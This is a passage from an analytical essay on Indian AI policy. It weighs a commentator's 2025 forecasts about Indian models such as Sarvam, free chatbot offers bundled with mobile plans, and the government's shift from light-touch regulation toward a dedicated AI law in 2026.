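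Kumar replied that Sarvam had bought the GPUs for Token Factory privately and had used the subsidised ones to train its own model. MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, found no misuse of public support and said that AI companies needed a way to earn money. He added that the government also used open-weight models because they kept its data in the country, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, Bordoloi (2026) was optimistic about India.

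Token Factory is close to what Aggarwal recommended in 2025, and it doesn't prove that Sarvam has given up on its own models. But customers would have less reason to want DeepSeek from Sarvam if Sarvam 105B could do the same work. The service is therefore modest evidence for Roy's forecast under its strictest reading, and the test scores are stronger evidence.

That is also the most natural reading. R1 caused a stir because it came close to the best American models, and no Indian model with a published independent score had done so by late 2026. On this reading Roy has been right for 22 months, but "the next few years" lasts until at least early 2028. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam has announced plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch. Krishnan said in November that the mission was supporting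 the work. Size alone won't make the model good, but its scores will be the next serious test of the forecast.

### The outsourcing companies and the head start

Roy's remark about the outsourcing companies has proved fairly accurate. The most prominent Indian models since then have come from startups and a university-led project. This shows that the outsourcing companies didn't lead, though they may have built models of their own.

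The head start of four to five years is harder to judge because Roy was talking about accumulated research and investment. Sarvam 105B reached the original R1's score about 14 months after R1 came out, which seems much too soon if India was four years behind. But a follower can catch up on test scores faster than it can build laboratories, partly by using methods the leader has published. Sarvam says its larger model saves memory with multi-head latent attention and its reinforcement learning uses a form of GRPO. DeepSeek had developed and published both methods.

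## The November 2025 call for light regulation of AI

In early November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-cost paid version of its chatbot. Google and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, had already announced free offers lasting a year or more. The BBC asked analysts what the companies stood to gain in *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*. It quoted Roy, who favoured light regulation of AI for the time being and expected more regulation later.

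### The free AI offers

Google worked with Reliance Jio, India's largest telecom company, and Perplexity with Airtel, which has the second-largest mobile network. The deals bundled free or discounted AI tools with monthly data packs. India had more than 900 million internet users, most of them under 24. China has a comparable number but restricts foreign services.

Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the BBC that the plan was to "get Indians hooked on to generative AI" and charge them later. Even if only 5 per cent of free users subscribed, he said, the number would be significant. For example, if a tenth of India's internet users took up a free plan, 5 per cent of them would be 4.5 million paying customers.

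The companies also stood to gain first-hand data from a large and varied population, which Pathak expected to improve their models. People ask chatbots about their health, work and families, and a company may train later models on those conversations, depending on the service's terms and settings. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not answer the BBC's questions.

The bundles also resemble the zero-rating plans that NASSCOM lobbied against a decade earlier. These bundles discount the AI service, not the data it uses, so the 2016 ban on discriminatory data prices presumably doesn't cover them. But an Indian startup selling a chatbot would have to compete with a free one that came with the customer's phone plan. Roy's quoted comments are about privacy and don't mention competition.

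### Roy's position

Roy said most users had always been "willing to give up data for convenience or something free", and he expected that to continue. The government would therefore have to step in and increase regulation as it worked out how to deal with this. He also wanted users to be more aware of what they were giving away, and clearer rules that didn't stifle innovation. For now he favoured "light-touch regulation", which would have to evolve "as the extent of potential harm becomes clearer".

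Light-touch regulation usually means relying on existing laws, guidance and voluntary commitments, without a dedicated AI statute or prior approval of models. In the article, Roy doesn't define the term or say what kind of harm would justify stricter rules and who would decide that it had occurred. He may have said more in the interview, since the BBC used only a few sentences.

Roy's argument seems to be that strict rules now might stifle innovation, that nobody yet knows how much harm AI will do, that the harm will become clearer while there is still time to limit it, and that the government will then tighten the rules. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

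He hopes for more user awareness, but if people have always accepted this trade, as his first remark suggests, telling them more about it probably won't change many minds. A student offered a free year of a good chatbot may understand that the company keeps her conversations and accept anyway. Barring companies from training on conversations unless the user agrees would probably protect more people, because most users never change the default settings.

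### Early rules and innovation

In March 2024, MeitY told AI companies that they needed government permission before releasing "unreliable" models (Pattanaik, 2026, *From Guidelines to Law*). The ministry dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after the industry objected.

Every language model makes mistakes, so almost any of them could have counted as unreliable. A startup might have waited months for permission without knowing what test its model had to pass, a delay that a company the size of Google could have afforded. The episode supports Roy's caution about early rules, but the requirement didn't last long enough to show any effect on innovation. Prior approval is also about the heaviest form of regulation, and would be far more expensive for a company than having to explain what it does with users' conversations.

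Pattanaik, who wants India to pass an AI act, is worried because a single ministry issued the rule without a vote in Parliament, and such rules are as easy to reverse as to issue.

MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, the same week as the BBC article. They set out seven principles and recommendations in six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), they also recommend checking existing laws for gaps on matters such as liability, copyright and generative AI misuse, and propose an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute.

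The ministry said at the time that India didn't need a standalone AI law. On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament much the same, saying it could rely on existing laws and on the regulators of individual industries. Roy's view was therefore close to official policy when he gave it. The BBC article doesn't mention the Guidelines, so it is unclear whether he had them in mind.

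Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law and policy, defends this approach. He prefers to let experts in each sector write rules for their own field because so much about AI is still unknown. He also thinks India already has too many overlapping rules, with a Digital Competition Bill on the way, and doubts that it needs a separate AI law.

AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's 21-page guide to Indian measures on AI, covers MeitY, the competition authority, the securities regulator, the central bank and the national computer emergency response team, among others. A startup that sells AI tools to banks may have to follow overlapping rules from several of them, so the lack of an AI act doesn't necessarily mean that regulation is light.

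A critic of the Guidelines, writing in SCC Online's *human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026), thinks this arrangement places a heavy compliance burden on companies under the amended internet rules without giving them clear boundaries, and leaves users with no recourse for damages. If so, one clear statute might be easier on companies than the present mixture. Whether this critic or Bose is right depends largely on whether a new law would replace some of the existing rules or only add to them.

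Early rules on the free offers would probably have done little to slow innovation. The BBC reported that such offers would have triggered consent and data protection requirements in the European Union and South Korea, making them harder to launch at scale. A delay would have hurt people who couldn't afford a subscription, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from building a model.

### Harm that is hard to undo or to see

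Waiting is risky when the harm can't be reversed, as it can be with personal data. Suppose a woman describes an illness to a chatbot and the company trains its next model on the conversation. The company can later delete its copy of the conversation, but it can't separate out and delete the conversation's effect on the model's parameters, because that effect is mixed with those of an enormous amount of other text. The dependable way to remove her words is to retrain the model without them, which is expensive.

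A rule introduced in 2027 could stop further data collection but would do much less about data that companies had already used. This is a serious objection to Roy's position because the offers he was discussing began gathering data on their first day.

The objection has limits. Many conversations can't be recovered from a model trained on them, and companies can remove personal details before training. The stored copies may be the greater danger, since someone could steal or leak them, but a later rule could still order companies to delete them. The objection also supports early rules on consent and data, but doesn't show that India needed an entire AI statute in 2025.

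Roy might have accepted this much. Data was the only subject on which he said regulation would need to increase, and Parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, though it was not yet in force. Wanting that act to take effect quickly is consistent with wanting light rules for everything else about AI. Roy didn't say in his quoted remarks whether this was his view.

Some harm also goes unnoticed. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a computer system run by the state of Telangana wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name. Officials accepted the system's result. The state dropped thousands of families in this way and left them to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. No law required anyone to explain the decision or review it.

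The case weakens the assumption that harm will become clearer with time, although it doesn't involve a chatbot or a technology company and a rule about free subscriptions wouldn't have helped her. The family knew at once that something had gone wrong, but the officials who could have corrected it had no duty to check. A government has to require somebody to keep records and hear complaints if it wants to learn how often such systems fail. Those duties are fairly light, and a policy of waiting for evidence needs them from the start.

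### The turn towards a law in 2026

The government did act on deepfakes, where the harm was easy to see. In February 2026 it amended the internet rules to require platforms to take down AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The amendments exempt routine editing and good-faith educational work, and they require labels on deepfakes. Pattanaik calls the amendments India's first binding rules specific to AI.

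This is roughly what Roy had predicted about three months earlier. The government imposed the tight three-hour deadline under an act from 2000, which shows that rules can be strict without a dedicated law.

More than two years after Parliament passed the data protection act, the BBC reported that its implementing rules were still pending. The government issued them later in November 2025 and gave companies up to 18 months to comply with most of them, by which time a one-year free offer would have ended.

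In *Aligning AI with the Public Interest*, Urvashi Aneja (2026) gives a reason to expect such delays. Aneja argues that by the end of 2025, geopolitical anxiety, economic competition and corporate influence had consistently outweighed the political will to regulate AI. The free offers could make delays more likely, because a company with tens of millions of Indian users has more to lose from a strict rule, and many of those users would object if they lost the service.

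Even so, the official position changed during 2026. In June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said that India's information technology law predated the rapid rise of AI and the country might need a new legal framework. On 3 July Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He thought existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes. He wouldn't say when a bill might appear.

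Later that month Krishnan said that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to some of the most advanced models. He still wanted rules that didn't stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). Roy had used similar wording, although Krishnan was by then describing a law.

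Jain and Tiwari (2026) argued in August, in *India's AI Reckoning*, that India should abandon its light-touch stance and pass a comprehensive law, with protections for workers and against geopolitical shocks. Pattanaik wants duties that increase with the risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, and that bind the state as well as companies. Pattanaik cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most countries in the Global South have only non-binding frameworks. Such frameworks can set a direction but don't create enforceable rights.

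On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would cover safety, retraining for workers, inclusion and limits on harm, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). He called for a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools. For instance, a law might require labels on synthetic video, while software adds the labels and detects videos that lack them. He expected industry to be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, so even a dedicated law might leave companies considerable freedom.

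Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and now required a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. Such oversight might help in a case like the one in Hyderabad if it applied to government departments, but he gave no draft obligations.

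The paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), and the delay came amid international concern about AI and encryption. A short delay may produce a better paper. But it also shows a difficulty with waiting until the harm is clearer, because the advances that make a law seem more urgent can also lead officials to wait.

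Vaishnaw's threshold is much like the condition Roy set in 2025, when he said light regulation would have to change as the potential harm became clearer. Roy's view on whether India has reached that point is unknown. Searches by name found no later comment from him on AI, including on a dedicated law, deepfakes, jobs or the risks of advanced models, though these searches can miss a quotation inside a longer article.
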